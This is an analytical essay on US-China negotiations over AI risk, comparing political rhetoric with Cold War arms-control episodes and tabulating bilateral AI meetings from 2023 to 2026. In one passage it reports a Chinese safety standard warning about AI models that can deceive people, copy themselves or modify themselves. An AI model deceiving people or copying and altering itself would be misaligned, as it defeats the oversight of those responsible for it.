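Each claim calls for a different response. Good inspections could make a government comply even if it would like to cheat, so solving verification would address much of the worry about cheating. But it wouldn't persuade a government that didn't want an agreement. A speaker who says "You can't do a deal with China" doesn't tell listeners whether the right response is better sensors, better incentives or giving up on a deal.

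Chinese public statements contradict the simplest version of the first claim. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) notes that China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. In 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan that called for global solidarity in keeping AI safe and controllable. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see "a strong appetite for cooperation on risks", including with the United States.

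The 2023 initiative also calls for open sharing of AI technology and a fair share of its benefits for every country, which would suit a country that is behind in AI and cut off from the best chips. Beijing evidently wants some kind of agreement, but general statements about governance can't show whether it would accept a limit on what its own companies may build.

Doubts about verification often come from people who would like a deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls for cooperation with China, but its authors doubt that limits on development would last. Their reasons are technical, unlike those of politicians who distrust Beijing. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. The authors therefore put more hope in joint safety research and sharing the results,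 which would help even if other agreements failed.

Texts are least useful for judging whether China would cheat on an agreement. They can show who raises the concern, such as Senator Blumenthal, who questioned whether China was a trustworthy partner. Evidence about cheating itself would have to come from how China has behaved under earlier agreements and how easily others could have caught a breach. The answer also depends on the agreement, because China would gain much less from secretly breaking a promise to report accidents than from secretly breaking a limit on training models.

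#### A deal after victory

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a deal with China is possible, but only once the United States is clearly going to win the AI race. "That's when we offer a deal to China and other adversaries," he wrote in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay that Amadori and colleagues quote. In his view, China would know it could not win, and in return for accepting limits it would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

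This plan appeals to the side that expects to be ahead, since a losing rival has few alternatives. But Chinese leaders can read it too, and if they believe that Washington will negotiate only after it has won, they have a reason to race now or to sabotage the American effort before it succeeds. Aschenbrenner foresees the sabotage and hopes that the offer would prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he seems to assume China would not start a preventive war, and would then either accept American terms or be disarmed with acceptable losses.

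#### Suspicion of the people who want a deal

Some politicians and lobbyists attack the motives of Americans who propose cooperation instead of addressing whether China would keep an agreement. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation at an event with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded policy group American Edge Project, claimed that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign, according to Transformer.

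Claiming that anyone who wants an agreement is working for the other side may damage official talks more than claiming that China would cheat. A negotiator can respond to worries about cheating by asking for inspections, but has no similar response to a charge of disloyalty. A legislator who expects that charge may stay silent.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to find topics that negotiators from the two countries could usefully discuss. They read the documents in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each covered. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their own disagreements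 by discussion. The team left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

| Overlap | Concerns about AI | Ways of governing it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in new conditions; bias; systems that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
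| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries share most of the concerns but fewer of the remedies. Agreement is weak on disclosure of information, which is a problem for an incident channel because a government can't pass on a warning that its own companies never gave it. Stronger agreement on concerns than on remedies is also to be expected in documents of this kind, because a company loses nothing by agreeing that AI should be reliable, whereas a rule on liability could be expensive.

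American and Chinese documents both mention that AI might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but they treat the risk very differently. American officials wanted to know how much an AI system would add to what a person could already do with the internet. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee included chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard and removed them from a later one. Negotiators could therefore agree to test for "dangerous capabilities" and then run quite different tests. The theft of model weights would be easier to discuss, because both sides described their concerns about it in similar terms.

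The American half of the comparison is now dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Some of the agreement the study found may no longer exist, although the researchers point out that American interests in setting standards and restricting chip exports have persisted through changes of president.

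Wasil and Durgin searched for statements in which senior scientists, company leaders and officials acknowledged that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and found them in both China and the United States. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. A Chinese safety standard included a warning to companies about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Four US senators warned in 2024 that AI could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

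Because they looked for people who acknowledged these dangers, their collection can't show how common the concern is. They describe it as neither systematic nor comprehensive. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans discussed loss of control much more widely than Chinese sources did. Still, according to The Wire China, American policymakers fairly often hear that nobody in China takes extreme risks seriously, and a few statements are enough to refute that claim.

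Shared fear is weaker evidence that the two governments would accept a deal, because both can worry about losing control of AI and still disagree about who should slow down. American officials might conclude that it is safest for careful American companies to develop advanced AI first, and Chinese officials might think the same about their own companies.

### What Amodei and Altman have said about China

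Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both warned about China and both supported international arrangements.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to advanced chips. According to *Transformer*'s description of the plan, the democracies would then either offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's benefits in return for political change or confront them with a stronger military. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, he wrote that democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail".

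In September 2026, Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that countries begin with narrow bans, though he still saw a Chinese lead as dangerous. His position had changed most on timing. In 2024, he wanted democracies to secure their advantage before making an offer, but in 2026 he wanted some agreements while the outcome was still open. The newer sequence is easier for Beijing to accept, because China could agree to a ban on helping bioterrorists without first conceding defeat.

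Altman's statements have varied with his audience since at least 2017, when he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of government money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. In May 2023, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international agency to oversee superintelligence. Less than two years later, OpenAI urged the Trump administration to make sure that "American-led AI" prevailed over authoritarian AI built by the Chinese Communist Party.

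Altman also appeared before the Security Council in September 2026. A Chinese official trying to predict OpenAI's behaviour would probably learn more from the political spending of the company and its leaders than from their statements to diplomats. In August 2025, Brockman, who had co-signed the proposal for an international agency, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

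## Earlier negotiations that followed hostile or conciliatory speeches

Outsiders can't yet tell how Chinese leaders interpreted what Amodei and Altman said about their country. Historians have better evidence about older negotiations, because they can now read private letters written around the time of a speech, and sometimes what the leader it was meant for thought of it. This section examines four episodes: Kennedy's call for peace with the Soviet Union in 1963, the false "missile gap" of the preceding years, Reagan's change of tone in 1983 and 1984, and Obama's public threats over Chinese cyber theft in 2015.

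### Kennedy's peace speech and the test ban

On 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy asked graduates in Washington to re-examine their attitudes to peace, the Soviet Union and the Cold War. In *American University Commencement*, Kennedy (1963) used what would now count as partner framing when he pointed out that the two strongest countries would be the first targets in a total war. He also claimed that negotiation could work, because even very hostile nations would keep treaties that served their own interests. He then announced that American, British and Soviet representatives would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a ban on all nuclear tests, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't.

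Two agreements followed within seven weeks. The first set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the second, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. On 26 July, the day after negotiators initialled the treaty, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that Kennedy's speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech, in the State Department's published records, adds that Khrushchev wanted Kennedy to take its positions further. Khrushchev therefore had a reason to flatter Kennedy, but his remark is still unusually direct evidence that a speech pleased the person it was meant to persuade.

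The order of events makes the speech look less decisive.

| 1963 | What happened | Private or public |
|---|---|---|
| April | Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan offer to send senior envoys to Moscow | Private |
| By 10 June | Khrushchev accepts | Private |
| 10 June | Kennedy gives his speech and announces the talks | Public |
| About 14 June | Khrushchev mentions a partial test ban to the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak | Private |
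| 20 June | The two governments sign the hotline agreement | Public |
| 26 June | Kennedy attacks communism in Berlin | Public |
| 2 July | Khrushchev offers a partial test ban | Public |
| 25 July | Negotiators initial the treaty | Public |

Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke. Macmillan told the House of Commons on 18 June that the Soviet leader had accepted a proposal made in their letters (Hansard, 1963). He refused a member's request to publish the letters, saying that in his experience publication "is not helpful". The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, a secret American account written that summer, also traces the decision to private exchanges among the three leaders.

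The speech came out of private contacts. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who campaigned against nuclear tests, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. In April he found Khrushchev angry about inspections. Khrushchev had believed that the Americans would accept two to four a year, had persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three, and had then heard Kennedy ask for more. After six hours he accepted that this was an honest misunderstanding, but he said the next move was up to Kennedy. Cousins went home and proposed the speech, according to Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*. Wittner relies partly on Cousins's own memoir, which may exaggerate his role, but Kennedy did use the phrase "honest misunderstanding" in a private letter that same month (*Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*). Khrushchev had asked for a move, so he was presumably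 watching for one, and the same speech might have achieved much less with a leader who wasn't.

The speech could have affected the terms even though it didn't produce the talks. Until late spring Khrushchev had rejected a partial ban out of hand, and he raised the idea with Spaak about four days after Kennedy spoke. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, credit the private letters and then the speech with easing tensions. American officials didn't notice the change at first. At a planning meeting on 13 June, Harriman was not optimistic, and said that if they expected a refusal they should stay at home or treat the trip as propaganda. Officials in Washington gave the partial ban serious attention only after Khrushchev's public offer.

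Khrushchev also had his own reasons for accepting a partial ban. He told Harriman on 15 July that he would allow no inspections, and a partial ban didn't need any. Harriman concluded that Khrushchev's first concern was his quarrel with China. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the negotiations explains that Beijing would be isolated if most countries joined the treaty and China refused. Kennedy also wanted to isolate China's nuclear programme. These motives give considerable support to the view that interests alone decide how negotiations turn out.

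Kennedy gave up less than he seemed to when he pledged not to test in the atmosphere, though the pledge resembled the kind of gesture that Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance recommends. Officials proposed it partly because they expected the Soviets to begin another series of tests soon, while the United States would not be ready until the summer of 1964. A government in that position could have made the same pledge even if it planned to exploit its rival. The pledge may still have reassured Khrushchev if he didn't know the American schedule.

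#### How much the missile crisis explains

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis is the main alternative to Kennedy's speech as an explanation for both agreements, and it is clearly the better explanation for the hotline. Both governments had proposed faster communication between leaders earlier in 1962, but the Soviets offered it only as part of a plan for general disarmament. In December, after the crisis, the Americans proposed a link that did not depend on a wider agreement, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Kennedy's speech mentions the line as something already proposed. The ten days between the speech and the hotline agreement would hardly have been enough to negotiate from scratch how to divide the costs and route a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and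 Helsinki.

The Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to want a test ban, but the negotiations were stuck again within months. In a joint letter in April 1963, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Kennedy and Macmillan admitted to "an impasse". Fear of another such crisis can't by itself explain why the talks stalled in the spring and moved forward in June.

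#### A hostile speech in the middle of the talks

Kennedy meant to give a conciliatory speech in Berlin on 26 June, but he improvised after looking over the Wall. He told an enormous crowd that people who say "we can work with the Communists" should come to Berlin. American Heritage's *Ich bin ein Berliner* describes his dismay when he realised what he had said, and his attempt to repair it at a university later that day. Six days later, also in Berlin, Khrushchev publicly offered a partial ban. He may have attributed Kennedy's outburst to the audience. The leaders had already reached an understanding in private, and one hostile speech did not undo it.

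Kennedy's speech of 10 June drew criticism at home, where the Columbus Dispatch called it an "appeasement cue", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. Kennedy still needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, and friendly words about Russia would not win them over. The Chiefs approved the treaty once the White House accepted their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring.

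That bargain probably annoyed Moscow. The American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson had considered telling the Soviet ambassador, and may have told him, that the United States would hold back on underground tests unless the Soviets overdid theirs. According to the August memorandum, the Soviets must see the new safeguards as "a low blow". In terms of Putnam's two tables, a promise that won votes at home contradicted a hint that had helped abroad. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

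### The missile gap

Khrushchev had a reason to refuse inspectors. In his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, he wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Few Americans suspected this, and American politicians had spent the previous years saying the opposite.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence analysts thought the Soviets might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Democrats, including Senator Kennedy, accused President Dwight Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind. Eisenhower doubted that it had, partly because spy planes had found no sign of a large deployment, but he couldn't say so without revealing the flights.

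Within weeks of Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters privately that there was no missile gap, or none in the Soviets' favour, and the White House disowned the remark. By September, analysts using satellite photographs had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, but the Soviets had only about four.

The build-up went ahead regardless, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. In a speech in San Francisco that year, McNamara said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

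Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a false story about a race having real consequences, but the story was not the only cause. Eisenhower had already started the main missile programmes, and Kennedy kept expanding them after he learned the story was false. The political scientist Desmond Ball argued in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that the final numbers depended heavily on bargaining with Congress and the armed forces. Kennedy had also campaigned on the claim that the country was weak and could not easily announce that it was already strong enough, so the claim may have mattered more as a promise to voters than as a belief.

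Correcting the story in public was also risky. In October 1961, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech that made American superiority plain. Some historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year. Truthfully announcing a large lead can frighten a rival more than falsely claiming to be behind.

Talk of a missile gap didn't stop negotiations. The three nuclear powers suspended their tests in late 1958, and by the spring of 1960 they had narrowed their differences on a test ban to the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground explosions. The chance of agreement at the Paris summit that May ended when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The plane was looking for, among other things, the missiles that would have settled the argument about the gap.

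### Reagan's two tones

Ronald Reagan used his most famous hostile phrase on 8 March 1983, when he warned evangelical Christians in Florida against ignoring "the aggressive impulses of an evil empire". He was speaking about American politics, hoping to dissuade clergy from supporting a freeze on nuclear arsenals, and according to the Center for History and New Media he had not planned a major speech. The Miller Center's transcript shows that he also promised to persuade Moscow of America's peaceful intentions. He repeated offers to halve strategic ballistic missiles and to eliminate land-based intermediate-range ones, and the second offer became the core of the treaty he signed in December 1987.

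Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled in his memoirs that General Secretary Yuri Andropov and the foreign and defence ministers sent the Politburo a furious memorandum about Reagan, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). But two weeks after the Florida speech, Reagan had also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. We can't tell from the memorandum's timing how much of the anger was about the insult and how much was about the plan.

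Some Soviet officials wanted better relations whatever Reagan said. Anatoly Chernyaev, who later became Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, recorded in 1983 that he had proposed working towards normal relations with Washington "at all costs" (*The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev*).

#### The war scare

Relations became much worse that autumn. In September Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Reagan called it a crime against humanity. Andropov replied that the Reagan administration had "finally dispelled" any illusions that Moscow could deal with it, as TIME's *Men of the Year* reported. In November the first new American missiles reached western Europe, and the Soviets walked out of the talks on intermediate-range weapons.

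In the same month, NATO practised its nuclear launch procedures in an annual exercise called Able Archer. Soviet air units in central Europe went on alert, and American intelligence later learned that the alert had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. General Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, had seen only part of the evidence when he advised against raising real American readiness in response. He wrote in 1989 that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known the rest.

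American analysts disagreed for years about whether the Soviet fear was real. In 1984 they called it propaganda, but in 1990 a presidential advisory board that had conducted more than 75 interviews concluded that this judgment had been too confident. The board believed that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", according to the National Security Archive (2015), a research institute that won the release of the board's report.

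If the fear was real, speeches were probably not its main cause. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had started looking for signs of a surprise attack in 1981, two years before Reagan spoke of an evil empire. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the war scare, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, attributed the fear to the shifting military balance and the new Pershing II missiles, which Soviet leaders thought could kill them before they could respond. A study published by the CIA concluded that the rhetoric of 1983 was more a consequence of tension than a cause of it. Hostile speeches may still have made an ambiguous exercise look more sinister, but that effect is much harder to document than the fear of missiles.

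#### The softer speech

On 18 November 1983, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. The next day, his officials discussed the need for a speech on relations with Moscow, and Jack Matlock of the National Security Council began drafting it that month, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech. Reagan delivered it on 16 January 1984. He imagined an ordinary Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, meeting an American couple and finding they had much in common.

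Those dates suggest that the war scare caused the change of tone. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser at the time, denied this in 1988. He said Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and turn to diplomacy in his second, and that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending. The National Security Archive (2025), which republished McFarlane's account after the State Department removed it from the official history, points out that the diary contradicts his portrayal of Reagan as unmoved.

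Reagan's diary is the better evidence of his mood, since he wrote it at the time. But McFarlane may be right that the change had begun earlier. In February 1983, weeks before the "evil empire" speech, Secretary of State George Shultz suggested that Reagan meet Ambassador Dobrynin, and Reagan answered "Great", according to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*. Reagan may have already planned to open talks eventually, and the scare may have made him do it sooner.

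The softer speech had few visible results at first. In February 1984, Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko accused the United States of recklessness. *Moscow's Hot War of Words* (Greerson, 1984) quoted him to argue that the Kremlin was the worse offender. That argument is unsurprising from the conservative Heritage Foundation, but Gromyko's words are still useful evidence. Reagan met Gromyko that autumn, and TIME's *Holding Their Ground* (1984) reported no breakthroughs. Despite poor relations, the two governments agreed in 1984 to modernise the hotline, which gave them a way to warn each other.

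Arms talks resumed in March 1985, the week Gorbachev took power. He met Reagan in Geneva that November and in Reykjavik a year later. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles include limits on Reagan's missile defences, and the two leaders signed the treaty that December. This was almost five years after the hostile speech and almost four after the friendly one.

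So much changed in between that neither speech can be credited with much. Two Soviet leaders died, and Reagan's advisers changed. An interviewer in Russian Life (2013) emphasized that Shultz had replaced Alexander Haig and Matlock had replaced Richard Pipes. Some American politicians say that military strength forced Moscow to make concessions. Gorbachev, Dobrynin and Chernyaev all denied that American arms had intimidated them, and Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, credits pressure from the peace movement instead. When reporters in Moscow asked Reagan about the "evil empire" in 1988, he said he had been talking about another time.

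Reagan's hawkish reputation may have helped him at home. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, which fits the advantage that hawks have in survey experiments. According to an account published by the Hoover Institution, Soviet leaders sometimes found it convenient to deal with firm anti-Communists such as Nixon, and they worried about Reagan in 1980 because they were unsure what he would do. This differs from the experiment in which Americans trusted a Russian hawk's gesture less than a dove's. Professional diplomats may care more about whether a leader is predictable than whether he is friendly, though Reagan's predictability did not help the talks until Gorbachev came to power.

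### A public threat and the 2015 cyber agreement

American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing commercial secrets. In May 2014, the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with breaking into American companies, and Beijing suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in protest. In April 2015, President Barack Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions for cyberattacks. At the end of August, the Washington Post reported that his administration was preparing to impose them on Chinese companies, weeks before Xi Jinping's planned state visit to Washington. In mid-September, Obama told business leaders that he was preparing measures to show Beijing that the United States was more than mildly upset.

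By then Xi had sent Meng Jianzhu, his senior security official, to Washington for several days of negotiations. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The commitment did not cover ordinary spying. They also agreed to hold regular ministerial talks and set up a hotline for cyber cases.

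The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China. It reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that the number of networks these groups broke into had dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016.

Most of that decline came before the agreement. FireEye dated it from mid-2014 and suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against corruption, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. The corruption campaign would have given military hackers who stole secrets for private profit a reason to stop, regardless of what Obama said. FireEye also counted only the break-ins it detected, so some of the apparent decline may reflect hackers becoming more careful. The security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers tried to break into American technology and drug companies within a day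 of the announcement.

The improvement didn't last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement, though he accepted that attacks had fallen sharply after it. A month later, American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers and accused Beijing of breaking its promise. By then the two countries were in a trade war. China may never have meant to comply for long, or it may have complied while it valued good relations, and the record fits either explanation.

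Obama's threat differed from most hostile statements about AI because it named the behaviour he wanted Beijing to stop and the penalty for continuing. Beijing could avoid the sanctions by making a promise. A Chinese official who hears that America must win the AI race has no equivalent way to satisfy the speaker.

### Timing, private channels and reputation

The tone of the most recent speech was a poor guide to how negotiations went next. Agreements followed within weeks of friendly words in 1963 and of threats in 2015. Talks broke down after harsh words in 1983, but friendly words in 1984 achieved little for a year.

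Private contact seems to matter more than public rhetoric. In 1963 and 2015, the governments were already discussing a specific proposal privately, and the public statement either signalled that a leader was ready to move or set a deadline. In January 1984, the Soviets had just walked out of talks over missiles that Reagan had no intention of removing, so there was no nearly finished deal for his speech to help. But governments open private channels because they already want something from each other, so the contact may only show that their interests had begun to overlap.

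The effect of a president's reputation is harder to isolate. Kennedy had run for president as a critic of American weakness and Reagan as a fierce anti-Communist, and the Senate approved both men's treaties by large majorities. Obama had no comparable reputation, but the cyber agreement was a political commitment and didn't need Senate approval.

Four cases could not prove a rule even if they all fit the same pattern. They are famous because something important followed, while hundreds of speeches that changed nothing are left out of such lists. There are also more possible causes than cases, so one can find some combination that fits all four. The result can even depend on which speech one counts. The 1963 case is conciliatory if one counts Kennedy's address of 10 June, but it can be classed as hostile if one counts his Berlin speech, which came closer in time to Khrushchev's public offer.

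### How AI differs from missiles

Kennedy could stop American nuclear tests in the atmosphere by giving an order, because the government owned the bombs. An American president who promised restraint in AI would be speaking for private companies, and might need a new law to make them comply. The 2015 agreement is a closer precedent. It prohibited theft that a government conducted or knowingly supported, so an official could deny knowing about hackers who worked for somebody else. An AI agreement with similar wording would let either government blame a breach on a company.

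In December 1962, the Americans argued that negotiators did not need to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the hotline. That made sense when presidents and party leaders commanded the weapons and would recognise a military crisis. The AI incident channel announced in 2026 depends on companies to report events, so it needs a written threshold more than the hotline did.

Missiles and explosions were also easier to check than AI is. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests from far away. Under the 1987 treaty, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors watched the gates of a factory in each country. The nearest equivalent for AI is counting large data centres, but inspectors would learn little from that about what the models inside can do.

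A false AI gap could last longer than the missile gap did. Outsiders can test the models that companies release, which limits how inaccurate claims about those models can be, but they can't test models that a company or an army keeps secret. Photographs of launch sites settled the argument about missiles in 1961, but a government that wanted to disprove a claim about its secret AI systems would have to let its rival examine them. Khrushchev faced a similar choice over inspectors and preferred to let the Americans overestimate Soviet missile strength.

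## Public statements set beside the US-China AI talks

Historians can read what Khrushchev told an American negotiator about Kennedy's speech, but outsiders don't know what Xi's advisers have told him about Trump's. The best public evidence on the AI talks is the order in which leaders made statements, their governments acted, and meetings produced results.

AI came up at eight meetings between the two governments from November 2023 to November 2026. The table pairs each meeting with statements that leaders and ministers made before or during it. It also lists hostile acts from the same months, because people could blame a speech for damage caused by a new export control.

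| Meeting | Public statements | Hostile acts | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | June: Biden calls Xi a dictator | October: the US tightens chip controls | Agreement to hold government talks |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | March: Biden tells Congress that America is well placed to win the competition with China | Same day: the US raises tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips | An exchange of views |
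| Lima, 16 November 2024 | September: Biden tells the UN that AI safety needs as much urgency as the race | October: the US restricts investment in Chinese AI | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Busan, 30 October 2025 | February: Vance's speech in Paris. July: the American plan "Winning the Race" and China's governance plan | April: US tariffs on China reach 145%. October: China restricts rare earth exports | The Chinese account lists AI as a field for cooperation |
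| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | November 2025: Bessent says the countries will always be rivals but can do things together. May: he says talks are possible because America leads | The US sanctions Chinese firms and accuses Chinese entities of stealing AI | A general direction with few specific measures |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | June: Bessent calls a Chinese lead America's "biggest risk" on AI. September: Trump calls fears of AI a hoax | The US refuses to discuss its chip controls | An American proposal for incident alerts |
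| Washington, 24 September 2026 | Trump rejects a "globalist scheme" and wants to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi wants it "under human control" | The chip controls stay in place | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | 10 November: Bessent wants "no illusions" about differences. At the summit, Trump warns against regulation and Xi repeats his call for human control | 16 November: the US tightens chip controls | An understanding on military AI, according to Bessent alone |

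Leaders talk about China so often that someone could fill almost every row of the table with friendlier or harsher statements. The table can show that hostile statements preceded a meeting, but not how hostile a government sounded overall.

### Whether hostile words stopped the talks

Biden called Xi a dictator again a few hours after their meeting in Woodside. The Chinese foreign ministry called the remark irresponsible, but Beijing still sent a delegation to Geneva for the AI talks six months later. While the delegations were meeting, the White House announced that it would raise the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100%. Hostile statements therefore don't always stop talks.

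The strongest evidence for the opposite view comes from 2025, when American leaders talked repeatedly about winning in AI and the two governments held no AI talks. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned other governments against relying on technology from authoritarian regimes. A Chinese vice premier was attending the summit.

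In its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, published on 23 July, the White House told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that discuss AI. Three days later in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented China's plan for global AI governance and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Roytburg reports that China launched the organisation a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

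The two plans were more alike than their titles. The American plan also included government testing of frontier models for national security risks. China's offer of cooperation was partly a bid for influence among countries that worry about depending on American companies.

Vance's speech can't have started the gap in the talks, because the two governments had already failed to arrange a second Geneva round in the second half of 2024, when Biden was still president and his speeches on AI stressed safety. American language about the race also didn't soften before the talks resumed. In June 2026, Bessent was still presenting a Chinese lead as the main danger (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Three months later, he proposed the alert system to He Lifeng.

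American leaders did change how they spoke about Xi. In November 2025, shortly after the Busan meeting, Bessent said he felt "very good" about the two presidents' relationship, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). A year later in Shenzhen, Trump called Xi "my friend" and told him they would never have a problem while they were both in charge. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, adds that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

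The talks tracked this personal warmth more closely than statements about AI. A study that counted only statements about the AI race would miss the warmth, although Chinese officials would certainly notice both. But the warmth began at about the same time as the trade truce, so it may be another sign that the two governments wanted calm.

### Whether hostile words narrowed the agenda

Biden's government talked more about AI safety than Trump's has, but its agreements with China were about as narrow. It held one exchange of views with China and got a promise about nuclear weapons. Trump's government has a dialogue, an unfinished incident channel and an understanding on military AI that China has not confirmed. As far as is known, neither president has proposed limiting what companies may develop.

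Chip controls were not up for negotiation in either period. Before Geneva, American officials ruled out technical collaboration and gave no sign that they would bargain over exports. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that in New York, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded. Stanciuc describes these controls as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

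The agenda was about the same size in both periods, which suggests that harsh language did not greatly narrow it. But AI also became much more capable between the two periods, which gave both governments more to worry about. The table can't rule out that growing fear widened the agenda while harsher language narrowed it.

Under the model of costly pledges, specific refusals should bind a leader more than vague ones, and the record fits that prediction fairly well. Washington kept to Greer's specific refusal and tightened the controls two months later. After vaguely rejecting a "globalist scheme", Trump approved a new arrangement with China within days. But Greer's words may not have bound anyone. He was probably describing a settled policy, and the controls might have stayed the same if he had said nothing.

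The prediction that hostile speeches reduce the number of deals that would pass at home is harder to test. None of the AI agreements so far has needed a Senate vote, a new law or a public promise from a company, so the table would not show it if a speech turned half the Senate against deals with China.

### Trump's refusals and Bessent's proposals

Bessent made his proposal on a Sunday, during talks at the headquarters of JPMorgan, which had lent the two delegations a room. He told reporters afterwards that it was very important for the top two AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" with each other. Stanciuc reported the next morning that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

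Trump spoke at the United Nations the next day. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he mocked people who warn that AI could kill everyone, comparing them to people who warn about climate change. He also said that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot" (The Straits Times, *Trump at UN*, 2026). By the weekend, China had agreed to the channel.

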